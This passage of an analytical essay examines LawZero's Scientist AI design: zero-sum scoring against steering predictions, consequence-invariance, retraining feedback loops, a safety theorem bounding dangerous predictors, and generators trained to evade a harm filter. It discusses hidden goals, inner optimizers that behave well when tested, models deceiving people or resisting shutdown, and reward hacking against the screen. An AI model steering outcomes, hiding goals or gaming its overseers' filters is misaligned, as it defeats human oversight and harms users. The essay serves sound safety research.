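*S*<sub>1</sub> = *s*(*p*<sub>1</sub>) − *s*(*p*<sub>2</sub>)

where *s* is an ordinary proper scoring rule and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two predictions for the action that people took. The second predictor's score is the reverse, so the two always sum to zero. Steering people towards a predictable action makes the task easier for both predictors and leaves the difference unchanged. Each can gain only by being more accurate than its rival.

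In the guardrail example, an honest rival would report 0.40 for abstaining. If the scaffold chooses the action with the best forecast from either predictor, it abstains. The dishonest predictor's expected log loss is then 2.77, and its rival's is 0.67. Hudson proved that under this kind of rule every equilibrium leads to the action people most prefer, with honest predictions about that action. He also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to appear by accident.

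The proof assumes that every predictor has access to the true probabilities. Two real predictors that lack the same information could both miss the danger. Predictors whose only goal is to maximize their scores cannot both gain by colluding, because the scores sum to zero, but this argument does not cover predictors that have acquired another goal.

Hudson's experiments used a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately let training calculate how each prediction would affect the decision. Without competition, the networks became most accurate about the actions people took, while their average accuracy across all actions rose, then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results levelled off early. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

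In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer and compared ways of removing that behaviour. One method stopped training from calculating the effects of predictions, much as if the network were learning only from historical data. Another, competition between two differing predictions from the same network, reduced steering faster and further. This is a reason for LawZero not to start from a network that has already learned to steer, because removing the reward for steering may not remove all of the behaviour.

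### Keeping consequences out of the score

Armstrong and O'Rorke let the oracle earn a reward only while its answer is kept from the world. Bengio and colleagues release the answer but exclude the world's response to it from the training score.

Their Predictor must learn to answer questions about its own forecasts as interventions. Asked what happens if the newspaper publishes 0.05, it should give a 0.05 probability of failure, and for 0.99 it should give 0.99. Both answers are honest, and training has no reason to favour the future described by either. Because the training data stay fixed, no record of what depositors did after a release can enter the score. (Choosing which of the two forecasts to publish is the scaffold's job.)

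This also guards against the Q-learning agent's mistake, because the Predictor is not allowed to treat its own choice of 0.99 as evidence that the bank was already in trouble.

Bengio and colleagues apply the rule of consequence-invariance to the training objective, the method of updating the network and the choice among saved versions. The rule bans explicit signals based on consequences, whether "realized, predicted, or desired". It covers predicted consequences because engineers could otherwise simulate a deployment and reward the Predictor for the simulated results. One construction they suggest splits the objective into a part that explains past data and a part that extends those explanations into the future. Errors in the second part cannot alter the first, so the Predictor cannot revise its view of the past to make a convenient future look likely.

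The drawback is that the Predictor cannot learn during the run from how people respond to it. It has to infer their reactions from older cases, such as what depositors did after other warnings. Bengio and colleagues assume that future causal mechanisms have already operated in the past, and they suggest adding small artificial cases in which a forecast affects its outcome. I doubt this would be enough for the first oracle that people trust far more than any newspaper or central bank.

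### What does it mean to be indifferent between futures?

Reading the training code can show whether training follows the rule against explicit signals. *Consequence-invariance* also has a mathematical definition, which requires training to treat equally likely futures alike.

Suppose someone will toss a fair coin tomorrow, and we swap the labels "heads" and "tails" in every possible future, including in any forecasts about the coin. The past is unchanged, and each relabelled future is as likely as the original. An indifferent predictor should give the same probability to heads before the swap as to tails after it.

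In general, let σ be a one-to-one rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and gives every event the same prior probability as before. A predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ and every question it can take,

*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*)

σ*Q* denotes the predictor that answers the relabelled questions. A training objective *J* is invariant if *J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*). A training process is invariant if relabelling any two predictors by σ does not change the chance of moving from the first to the second.

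The Bayesian posterior has this property because it depends on the prior, which σ preserves, and on past data, which σ does not change. A useless predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also has the property, so invariance does not imply accuracy. Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the objective and the training process, because a newly initialised network will almost certainly break the symmetry by chance.

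Suppose two predictors are equally accurate, but deploying one makes heads more likely, and the objective scores that one higher for this reason. If we exchange the labels, an objective that rewards heads should score the other predictor higher. But an invariant objective must give each predictor the same score as before, so the requirement rules out rewarding heads in this way.

The bank case is harder because failure and survival are not equally likely, so a relabelling can't just exchange them. Suppose that after a forecast of 0.05 there are twenty equally likely detailed futures, and the bank fails in one. A relabelling can exchange that future with one of the others, so an invariant objective can't single it out. But the only description of the other future may be a long list of random events, which may be too long for the Predictor because it accepts only questions of limited length.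 Bengio and colleagues say that the protection's strength depends on how many such alternatives the Predictor's language can express. They call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

### A random walk and its blind spot

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a point that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. Before each step, the system publishes the probability that the point will go right. If the published probability is between 0.25 and 0.75, it becomes the actual probability. A lower forecast makes the actual probability 0.25, and a higher one makes it 0.75.

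Suppose a predictor chooses its forecasts to bring the point to 10. It can publish 0.75 whenever the point is to the left of 10 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right. Although every forecast is correct, a point that starts at zero drifts right by half a step per move on average, reaches 10 after about 20 moves and then hovers around it.

Now reflect the line around zero, exchanging left and right in the random events and the forecasts. If *z* is the point's position, an invariant predictor must satisfy

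*Q*(right | *z*) = 1 − *Q*(right | −*z*)

An invariant predictor that publishes 0.75 at position 4 must publish 0.25 at position −4, and any invariant predictor must publish 0.5 at zero. If it pulls towards 10 on one side of zero, it must pull equally towards −10 on the other. The predictor aiming for 10 publishes 0.75 at both 4 and −4, so it is not invariant.

But a predictor can satisfy the equation and still pull the point towards zero, by publishing 0.25 at every positive position and 0.75 at every negative one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a target at the point of symmetry is not protected. The same symmetry would also permit a predictor that pushes the point away from zero, towards whichever of 10 and −10 is nearer. If the harm were leaving the middle of the line in either direction, the symmetry would not prevent it.

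A second example uses a ring instead of a line and shifts the starting position by a random amount after deployment. Every position is then equivalent to every other, so an invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular one. Few situations outside mathematics are this symmetrical. A solvent bank isn't equivalent to an insolvent one, for example, so the rule against explicit signals probably matters more in practice than the formal invariance.

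### How consequences could get back into training

LawZero's rule covers a single training run on fixed data. The Predictor's operator will eventually want a newer version, and by then the old version's forecasts will have changed some of the available data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a repeating cycle in which engineers optimise a model and its deployment then shifts the data. Bengio and colleagues allow a later run to include what happened after deployment, as long as it enters as ordinary records.

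What the next version learns depends largely on whether those records include the forecasts. If they show that the newspaper published 0.99 and the bank then failed, the next version can learn that the forecast helped cause the failure. If they show only that an apparently sound bank failed, it may learn that such banks are fragile and forecast 0.99 again. Publishing that forecast could cause more failures and add more records of the same kind, even though nobody rewarded a predictor for causing them.

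Consequence-invariance does not rule this out. Its relabellings must leave the past unchanged, and by the time the second version is trained, the first version's effects on the data are in the past. The relabellings therefore do not test for those effects, and each run can meet the requirement while the series drifts. Bengio and colleagues are right that a run on fixed data gives no reward for manipulating the next dataset. But if a company maintains several lines of predictors, starts each version from the previous one's weights and drops the lines with the highest loss on new data, it recreates population-based training, with months between rounds of copying. Training each version from scratch would weaken this effect. Withholding some forecasts at random would also help, by supplying records that no forecast had influenced. The scaffold's ordinary abstentions could not supply such records,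 because they occur when an answer looks dangerous rather than at random.

The consequences of predictions can influence the predictor much faster when engineers choose a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the network from some point in training. Suppose two checkpoints do equally well on the fixed data, but one would publish 0.05 for the bank and the other 0.99. A trial with real depositors would favour the second. LawZero's rule forbids choosing by such a trial and requires engineers to compare checkpoints on the fixed data alone. One choice between two checkpoints may have little effect, but Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that the risk grows as engineers compare more candidates and select more often.

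The ban is harder to keep when a deployed predictor causes damage. Any responsible operator would withdraw it and train another. But an operator that repeats this until the complaints stop has selected a predictor for an effect of its outputs, and the complaints may have stopped only because the harm became harder to notice. The operator should still withdraw the damaging predictor, but to avoid selecting the next one by its effects, it would need to find the cause of the damage, correct the data or the training method, and judge the replacement on fixed tests.

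Customers and managers can also select predictors without changing the training code, and the predictor they choose need not be the most accurate one. Hudson lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce steering. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes firms with *performative power*, which can use predictive models to steer populations towards outcomes that are more profitable for the firms. A bank might renew its contract with the forecaster whose reassuring figures keep depositors calm. A company that pays for an oracle might prefer a harm predictor that gives low estimates, because it lets more answers through.

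Bengio and colleagues exclude, in principle, any process in which deployment outcomes shape the selection of future predictors. Inside a laboratory, an auditor can check for this by examining the code and the records of which checkpoints the engineers kept. A developer could also let an independent body choose each new version using fixed data. Even then, deployment outcomes could affect which predictors stay in use, because customers could leave for a competitor whose predictor had effects they preferred.

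## Could hidden goals form in the predictor anyway?

LawZero's training rules remove any reward for what a prediction causes, but a network can acquire a goal that nobody rewarded. It might copy one from the people whose writing it learned from, or training might happen to produce a network with a planner inside it. Bengio and colleagues respond with a theorem that bounds the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor. The proof is short and sound, but how reassuring the bound is depends on two quantities that nobody has measured.

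### Goals that nobody rewarded

People write to get things, so their text records goals along with facts. A language model that learns to continue the emails of an employee who fears dismissal also learns how frightened employees plead, bargain and threaten. In its March 2026 overview, LawZero argued that such a model has no goals as a predictor of text, but that the text it produces often looks goal-directed because it imitates humans, who are agents. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper sympathetic to Scientist AI, suggests that imitation could explain some misbehaviour that doesn't benefit the user, such as peer preservation, in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs.

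The experiments so far don't isolate imitation as the cause of misaligned behaviour. Bengio and colleagues cite studies from 2024 to 2026 in which frontier models deceived people, resisted shutdown or behaved differently when they detected a test. Developers had generally trained those models with rewards as well as on text, so either could be responsible. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which they also cite, comes closer to isolating imitation. It found that fine-tuning a language model only to imitate narrow examples can make it misaligned on unrelated topics, but its main experiments started from models already trained as assistants. None of this work tests LawZero's defence against imitation, which is to train a network only on contextualized records.

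Training can also produce an *inner optimizer*, a network that itself searches for outputs that serve some objective. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training adjusts a network according to its answers, so it can't distinguish between two inner objectives that lead to the same answers. Suppose a Predictor's inner objective is to have the bank consult it as often as possible. During training, accurate answers serve that objective, so its loss is as low as an honest Predictor's. After release, it might give alarming figures so that the bank keeps consulting it.

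*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates the general problem with an invented word, "saferous", for a response that is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training and fails at deployment, the training examples fit "saferous" as well as they fit "safe". *The Off-Support Barrier* (2026) draws a related conclusion about networks that agree on every input they could meet in training but differ in safety on other inputs. Only a prior preference for some networks over others can distinguish them, because the training data can't. Choosing the right preference requires already knowing how to tell the safe networks from the unsafe ones.

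Gradient descent makes a hidden goal less likely than this may suggest. It changes a network in small steps, so the network would probably pass through a stage in which it sometimes mistook training for deployment and gave a distorted answer. That answer would raise the loss, and the next update would weaken whatever had produced it. Countless other networks would also do well in training and behave differently later, for example by crashing, and it is unclear why training would produce one with a hidden goal instead. However, a network too weak to detect any opportunity for manipulation would behave just like an honest one, and by the time it could detect one, it might also be able to detect training. It therefore remains unclear how often inner optimizers would appear.

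A predictor of people may also have to plan in order to predict them, in which case a good enough one would contain a planner. Suppose someone asks what a mathematician will conclude after two weeks of work on a problem. Unless the Predictor simulates her brain, it has to work on the problem itself, which means choosing which special cases to try and when to give up. Similarly, it can better estimate whether thieves will exploit the bank's flaw if it works out how they would do it.

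That seems right for hard questions, although a rough model of someone's habits is often enough to predict what they will do next. But being able to plan doesn't give a system a goal. A chess player who works out her opponent's best move doesn't want him to win. Likewise, a Predictor that plans a theft to estimate its likelihood is not outcome-seeking unless changing the effects of its estimate would change the estimate.

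The planning ability still matters because it would make a hidden goal more dangerous. A Predictor that planned well but misjudged what people want could also do well in training and later predict plans for the wrong goal. Bengio and colleagues consider a related case, where the system has to choose which databases to search or which programs to run. If a trained component makes those choices, they want to judge it by whether it lowers the training loss, never by its effect on the world.

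### Which Predictors count as dangerous?

A randomly initialised network has no coherent goals, and neither does the Bayesian posterior it is meant to approach. LawZero therefore sees the risk as hidden goals forming during the training in between. The theorem covers every step of that training, regardless of how a bad Predictor came about.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind its guardrail for the whole period of use would raise the log-odds of a harm *H*, such as theft from the bank's customers, by more than a limit, *A*<sub>safe</sub>, set by its designers. The increase is measured relative to a scaffold that abstains on every question. If the chance of theft under constant abstention is 0.003 and the limit is 1, a Predictor is dangerous when its deployment would raise that chance above about 0.008. Both probabilities come from the honest posterior,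 so underestimating its own effects doesn't make a Predictor count as safe. Lowering the limit reduces the tolerated risk but puts more Predictors in the dangerous set.

The theorem compares Predictors of similar quality. The training loss *J* measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior's, and only the posterior has a loss of zero. If we divide the range of losses into narrow intervals of equal width, such as 0.50 to 0.51 and 0.51 to 0.52, all possible Predictors whose loss falls in the same interval form a *loss band*.

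In principle, *J* covers every question the Predictor could be asked, including those it will get only after release. A "saferous" Predictor would then have a higher loss than an honest one. But training can cover only a sample of these questions, and a Predictor that goes wrong only on the others will look as good to the engineers as an honest one.

### The theorem and its proof

Before training, engineers set the network's weights at random. In each loss band, some fraction of these random Predictors is dangerous, and *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest of these fractions.

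Training may then raise the dangerous fraction within a band. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is an upper limit on the factor by which it does so, in any band and at any step. The theorem states that at every training step *t*,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

For the proof, let *A* be the set of dangerous Predictors and *B* a loss band. Let ν<sub>t</sub> be the probability distribution over Predictors after *t* steps, so that ν<sub>0</sub> describes the random start. Then

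ν<sub>t</sub>(*A*) = Σ ν<sub>t</sub>(*B*) × ν<sub>t</sub>(*A* | *B*)

≤ Σ ν<sub>t</sub>(*B*) × *C*<sub>bad</sub> × ν<sub>0</sub>(*A* | *B*)

≤ Σ ν<sub>t</sub>(*B*) × *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

= *C*<sub>bad</sub> × *R*<sub>shell</sub>

The first line splits the chance of danger by band. The second applies the definition of *C*<sub>bad</sub>, and the third replaces each band's initial dangerous fraction with the largest one. The band probabilities add up to one, which leaves the product.

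Suppose there are three bands, with initial dangerous fractions of one, two and five in a million, and training multiplies each fraction by at most ten. At some step, the Predictor has a 20% chance of being in the first band, 50% of being in the second and 30% of being in the third. The chance that it is dangerous is then at most 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 27 in a million. The theorem gives a looser bound of 10 × 5 = 50 in a million.

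The proof does not depend on *A* being a set of dangerous Predictors and would work equally well for Predictors that overestimate rainfall. The case for safety therefore rests on the claim that both quantities are small enough, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. Formally, they require only that *C*<sub>bad</sub> be finite, so it could be large enough that the bound exceeds one and rules nothing out.

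They expect *R*<sub>shell</sub> to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many coordinated errors. They expect *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be modest because training provides no signal about which Predictors would cause harm, so it could favour the dangerous ones only by accident. In its July announcement, LawZero described the resulting chance of a dangerous system as "extremely small", under stated conditions.

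One reason for caution about *C*<sub>bad</sub> is that training routinely makes rare networks common. Random weights almost never produce a good predictor, but training reliably does. The loss bands are meant to set this effect aside, because the theorem compares a trained network only with random networks that have the same loss. But nobody would deploy a Predictor with a high loss, and random networks with a low loss are so rare that no laboratory could expect to sample one. So for the Predictors that matter most, we can't observe the random networks needed for the comparison.

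Estimating danger from the share of possible networks that are dangerous is a *counting argument*. Others have used one to reach the opposite conclusion, that training will probably produce a schemer because so many of the networks that score well are schemers. In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nora Belrose replied that this argument fails without an indifference principle, a justification for treating the possibilities as equally likely. LawZero's argument needs a justification too. Its theorem does include explicit terms for the starting distribution and for how training changes it, but including *C*<sub>bad</sub> in the formula doesn't show that it is small.

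### Ten thousand errors or one?

Bengio and colleagues illustrate a small *R*<sub>shell</sub> with a mental-health chatbot whose replies the Predictor screens. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of many users who were healthy at the start. They suppose that this would take 100 wrongly approved replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 errors. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

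0.01<sup>10,000</sup> = 10<sup>−20,000</sup>

With a fraction this small, almost any value of *C*<sub>bad</sub> would be tolerable. Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the result of the calculation depends almost entirely on that assumption.

Suppose instead that one Predictor in a thousand has a defect that produces all 10,000 errors together, while the others err independently as before. The fraction that makes every error is now

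0.001 + 0.999 × 10<sup>−20,000</sup> ≈ 0.001

Testing one reply at a time would hardly reveal the change, because the share of Predictors that make any given error rises only from 0.010 to 0.011. Testing replies in pairs would work better, because the share that gets both wrong rises about elevenfold, from 0.0001 to about 0.0011.

If a Predictor fails to connect a single chatbot reply with a user's breakdown months later, it will give nearly the same probability of harm whether or not the chatbot sends the reply, and the guardrail will let the reply through. The Predictor will make this mistake with every reply to every user, even without a goal.

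Another reason to expect shared defects is that a neural network uses the same weights to answer every question, so a change that affects one answer usually affects many similar ones. This lets a network answer questions it has never seen, and a Predictor whose errors were all independent could hardly generalise. A network that learns one wrong thing could therefore make all 10,000 of the errors that look like an incredible coincidence in LawZero's calculation.

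LawZero's design partly defends against this by requiring that questions about harm get a minimum share of the training weight. A defect that spoils all of these answers would therefore raise the loss and move the Predictor to a higher band, but a narrower defect might not. Suppose questions about harm have 1% of the weight, one in a thousand of them concerns a critical reply, and an error adds 5 to the loss on that question. Getting all the critical replies wrong would raise the total loss by 0.01 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.00005. If the bands are 0.01 wide, the defective Predictor will almost always be in the same band as an otherwise identical sound one.

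### When dangerous errors cost little

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this kind of failure is possible, and they argue geometrically that dangerous Predictors are rare. They treat each question as a dimension, so a Predictor's errors together form a direction in a space with very many dimensions. Only some of these dimensions matter for the harm.

In the simplest case, all directions are equally likely within a band. If the band has *d* dimensions and *m* of them matter for the harm, then on average a share *r* = *m*/*d* of a Predictor's squared error falls in those dimensions. The chance that the share reaches some larger value *v* is at most

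exp(−(*d*/2) × [*v* ln(*v*/*r*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *r*))])

With a billion dimensions, of which 10,000 matter, the average share is 0.00001. If a Predictor becomes dangerous at a share of 0.01, the formula gives a chance below about 10<sup>−12,800,000</sup> that it is dangerous.

This case requires the loss to penalise errors equally in every direction. If the loss is nearly *flat* in the harmful directions, meaning that it barely penalises errors there, a Predictor can make large errors in those directions and stay within its band. The band is then stretched, like a cigar instead of a ball, and most of the Predictors in it have large errors along its length. Suppose the loss penalises squared errors in the 10,000 harmful directions 100,000 times less than in the others. Those directions would then account for about half of a typical Predictor's squared error, far more than the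 0.01 that makes it dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent behind their estimate of rarity "can collapse" when harmful errors line up with flat directions.

A shared defect also undermines the estimate, because it reduces the number of independent errors that must occur together from 10,000 to about one.

The appendix combines these considerations into a bound for each band:

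P(dangerous | band *B*) ≤ exp(*K* + *K*<sub>μ</sub> + ln *N* − *d*Ψ)

The term *d*Ψ measures how rare dangerous Predictors are in a neutral population, and flat directions make it smaller. *N* is the number of different error patterns that would produce the harm. *K*<sub>μ</sub> measures how much the random start favours dangerous Predictors compared with the neutral population. *K* measures how much training can add, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is at most the largest value of *e*<sup>*K*</sup> in any band at any step.

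*K* depends on whether dangerous Predictors share some feature that affects training, such as the size of their gradients or the curvature of the loss around them. For example, a network that estimates every kind of harm with the same crude shortcut might lie in a flat region of the loss, where noisy gradient descent may settle. Training would then produce more of these networks, even though nobody rewarded the harm. Consequence-invariance removes any direct signal in favour of dangerous Predictors, but Bengio and colleagues accept that it doesn't make *K* zero.

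They expect *K* to be roughly proportional to the number of errors the harm requires. If *K* equalled that number in the chatbot example, training could multiply the dangerous fraction by *e*<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>4,343</sup>. This increase would be harmless if the fraction started at 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. If the fraction started at 0.001, a tenfold increase would raise the bound to 1%, and a thousandfold increase would raise it to 100%, making it useless.

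The random start causes a separate problem, because an untrained Predictor would approve almost every reply from the chatbot. Bengio and colleagues suggest starting the network with log-odds near zero, so that it gives every statement a probability near 0.5. They consider this cautious because they assume that missing a danger requires a low estimate of harm. But the guardrail compares two estimates, and if both are near 0.5, the difference is near zero. If the chatbot is harmful without screening, almost every untrained Predictor is dangerous. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is then close to one, because it is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, and the theorem gives no protection at any step. (The problem is milder for the Predictor's own answers, since an untrained network has nothing dangerous to reveal.) The appendix's bound avoids this problem by treating each band separately,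 so high-loss Predictors from the start of training don't affect the estimate for the low-loss ones that people would deploy.

### What if training gets close to the posterior?

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that *C*<sub>bad</sub> is small. They argue that with enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and its guardrail approaches one that uses the posterior. If that ideal guardrail would keep the risk of the whole deployment within *A*<sub>safe</sub>, the trained system will too, in the limit.

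This result doesn't depend on *C*<sub>bad</sub>, but no real training run reaches the limit. The argument behind it also concerns accuracy over the distribution of questions people are likely to ask. At any finite stage of training, the Predictor may still be confidently wrong on some rare questions.

The ideal guardrail might also fail, because replies that each pass the threshold can add up to serious harm even if every estimate is correct. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the posterior's own guardrail is adequate over a whole deployment. Their main theorem depends on this assumption, at least in practice, because if the posterior is dangerous under their definition, predictors very close to it will generally be dangerous as well, and *R*<sub>shell</sub> can't be small.

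### Can the Predictor hide what it knows?

An inner optimizer would be less of a threat if people could find out what it internally represented as true. Getting a model to report this is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. In his summary of Bengio's views, Robert Wiblin explains that present language models may represent the truth internally but answer as some persona would. Scientist AI is meant to let anyone get the model's own beliefs directly by asking in ordinary language.

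The Explainer proposes intermediate statements that can reveal contradictions in the Predictor's probabilities. Suppose a hidden goal leads the Predictor to report a 0.02 chance of theft. The Explainer proposes the statement "exploiting the flaw requires an employee's login". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.9 and puts the chance of theft at 0.01 if a login is necessary and 0.6 if it isn't. These figures imply a total chance of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.069, which contradicts the reported 0.02, and training penalises such contradictions.

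The Predictor could remove the contradiction by raising the probability that a login is necessary to about 0.983. But it would then have to give compatible answers to other questions about logins, any of which might conflict with the bank's records. Requiring consistency therefore makes a lie harder to maintain, but a thorough enough lie can still be consistent. LawZero's March overview claims only that explicit reasoning should make goals "harder to hide, and easier to discover".

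Some of what the network has learned may also have no equivalent in language. Bengio and colleagues concede that an inner optimizer could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that a dangerous optimizer would have to produce a sustained pattern of errors at the guardrail, which the theorem already covers. This argument is only as strong as the estimate of how rare such patterns are, so a shared defect weakens it too.

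The posterior might also assign a high probability to a malicious agent being behind some of the data. Bengio and colleagues expect this to make the guardrail more cautious, because the harms such an agent would cause also become more probable. They distinguish predicting that a schemer exists from being one. This distinction seems sound for an exact posterior, but for a trained network it depends on whether the network's outputs match the probabilities it has learned.

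### A test that can only refute

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Engineers would initialise many networks at random, train many others in independent runs, and record the losses in both groups. Red teams, people who try to make a system fail, would then search for dangerous Predictors within narrow loss bands, especially those where training tends to end up. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small.

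Finding no dangerous networks would prove much less. If engineers examined 1,000 independently trained networks with a perfect test and found no dangerous ones, they could conclude with 95% confidence that training produces a dangerous network less than about 0.3% of the time. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million training runs. Real tests are also imperfect. The definition of danger refers to a posterior that nobody can compute, so a red team has to use a substitute. A Predictor with a hidden goal might also behave well whenever it detected a test.

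The random networks don't help much either, because almost all of them have high losses. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting methods from statistical physics that estimate how many states a system has at each energy, using loss in place of energy. They also suggest *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, which adds random noise to gradient descent so that it samples many networks instead of settling on one. Such methods could estimate the dangerous fraction in loss bands that random initialisation never reaches, but only if the samples are representative of the band. Bengio and colleagues accept that certification would need either this kind of calibrated sampling or a structural argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

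They propose a more practical check on *C*<sub>bad</sub>. Engineers could take networks with similar losses, some of which fail a stand-in test for danger, and see whether gradients, curvature or the optimizer's state predict which ones fail. Accurate predictions would suggest that training can favour dangerous networks by accident. To test for shared defects, engineers could also compare how often the same networks miss several different dangers with how often this would happen if the errors were independent. Unlike a search for a one-in-10<sup>20,000</sup> event, this could give an informative result with a few hundred small networks.

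A brief search in early October 2026 found no published critique of the theorem. *AI Safety*, a sympathetic paper, recommends supplementing the Predictor with varied and partially independent controls, which would be sensible even if the theorem's bound turned out to be small. But a control can't catch a defect it shares with the Predictor, and a second Predictor that learned from the same records in the same way might well have the same defect.

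## Does the generator learn to seek outcomes when its answers are screened?

LawZero's training rules and safety theorem apply to the Predictor, not to an outside model that writes candidate answers for the Predictor to screen. Screening alone does not train the outside model, but that model may learn to seek outcomes if engineers train it on the harm estimates. It may also already seek outcomes because of how its developer trained it.

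### A generator that never learns from the screen

Suppose 1% of a generator's answers are harmful and the harm predictor misses 1% of those. Out of 10,000 candidate answers, 100 are harmful, and the scaffold withholds 99 of them and releases one. If it also releases all 9,900 harmless answers, about 1 in 9,900 released answers is harmful, compared with 1 in 100 without the screen.

In general, if *h* is the harmful share of candidates, *m* is the predictor's miss rate and *f* is the share of harmless answers that the scaffold withholds by mistake, the harmful share of released answers is

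*hm* / (*hm* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*))

False alarms make little difference. If the scaffold withheld 5% of the harmless answers, about 1 in 9,400 released answers would be harmful. Volume matters more, because a service that screens a million candidates a day would still release about 100 harmful answers in that time.

The calculation depends on the generator writing the same mix of answers over time. If it does, experts can examine a sample of harmful candidate answers, count how many the predictor missed, and expect roughly the same miss rate next month. Users can still change the mix. A thief who rewords his question twenty times may get answers unlike any in the sample, but he has to search for them himself.

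The scaffold also has to keep its verdicts from the generator. If it sends a message that the last answer had a harm estimate of 0.30 and asks for another attempt, a language model can use that message to look for wording that passes, even if its weights are frozen. The scaffold can avoid this by discarding withheld answers without explanation.

### What happens when the harm estimate becomes a reward?

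Engineers have good reason to want the generator to learn from the screen, because users dislike refusals and every withheld answer wastes computation. With reinforcement learning, they could have the generator write many answers, get a harm estimate for each, and adjust the generator's weights to make answers with low estimates more likely.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a standard formula for an ideal version of such training, in which a penalty keeps the generator close to its starting point:

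new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × *e*<sup>*β* × reward</sup>

*β* is the strength of the training. Suppose first that a released answer gets a reward of 1 and a withheld answer gets 0. Training then makes harmless answers and missed harmful answers more likely by the same factor, so there are still 9,900 harmless answers for each missed harmful one. The generator has only learned to avoid answers that the filter would withhold.

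But nobody would train a generator merely to get its answers released, since an empty reply would do. The reward must also include usefulness, and a harmful answer can be very useful to the person who asked for it, as the bank's thief would confirm. Suppose a harmless answer earns 1, a withheld answer earns 0, and a harmful answer that slips through earns 4 because it contains everything the user wanted. The formula gives:

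| Training strength *β* | Share of harmful candidates that the predictor misses | Harmful share of released answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1% | 1 in 9,901 |
| 1 | 36% | 1 in 494 |
| 2 | 97% | 1 in 26 |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 1 in 2.2 |

The predictor is the same in every row and would still miss only 1% of the harmful answers that the original generator wrote. But the new generator writes different harmful answers, mostly ones that the predictor misses, so multiplying the two original percentages no longer gives the right result.

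The rewards in this example are invented, and real training might fall short of what the formula implies, because it can only reinforce a missed answer if the generator writes it. At a rate of one in 10,000, though, a training run with a million answers would include about a hundred missed answers. Human raters could lower the reward for any they recognised as harmful, which would leave the ones that neither the raters nor the predictor recognised.

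None of this trains the predictor to favor particular outcomes, because its weights stay fixed and it forecasts the effects of each answer as before. But a harm estimate is a forecast of what an answer will cause, so engineers who reward the generator for low estimates are rewarding it for the predicted consequences of its answers. Consequence-invariance bans this kind of signal from the Predictor's training.

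The generator and its training process together also pass the test for outcome-seeking, because once the bank repairs its flaw, further training makes a full description more likely. After training stops, the generator may keep answering as it did before the repair, unless it can use information about the repair to infer which answers would now get a low harm estimate.

### Low harm or a low estimate?

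This reward would be unsafe even with a perfect harm predictor. It would again produce an oracle that lies to the bank's engineer when a lie leads to fewer thefts, and the predictor would supply the forecasts that the generator needs.

An imperfect predictor introduces a different problem, because it can give a harmful answer a low estimate. Suppose the generator can either recommend an urgent security review or present the security flaw as a riddle about negative numbers. For the review, the estimated and true probabilities of theft are both 0.004. For the riddle, the true probability is 0.20, but the predictor estimates 0.002 because it doesn't account for what a thief could do with the riddle. If the two replies are equally useful, training favours the riddle. If engineers then correct the estimate to 0.20, training favours the review, although the bank's risk from each reply hasn't changed.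 A generator that sought low harm and understood the riddle would have recommended the review in both cases.

Training depends only on the predictor's estimate, so it rewards these two aims equally wherever the predictor is right. Light training might produce neither aim, only habits such as leaving out account numbers or advising the user to consult a professional. More training gives the generator more chances to find answers that the predictor misjudges.

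Improving the predictor helps, but it would have to be very good to remove the incentive completely. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that, trivial cases aside, a substitute reward is "unhackable" only if it ranks all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. For an oracle, the harm estimates would have to rank every generator that training might produce in the right order.

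### What experiments with fixed evaluators found

LawZero's Predictor does not exist yet, so no published experiment has trained a generator against it. The closest evidence concerns *reward models*, networks that developers train to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers then train a language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Overoptimization* occurs when further training raises this score but makes the answers worse.

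Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model would score higher. In the main comparison, they trained each small model on 90,000 pairs of answers. Finally, they optimized a language model against each small model and scored the results with the large one.

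The gold reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

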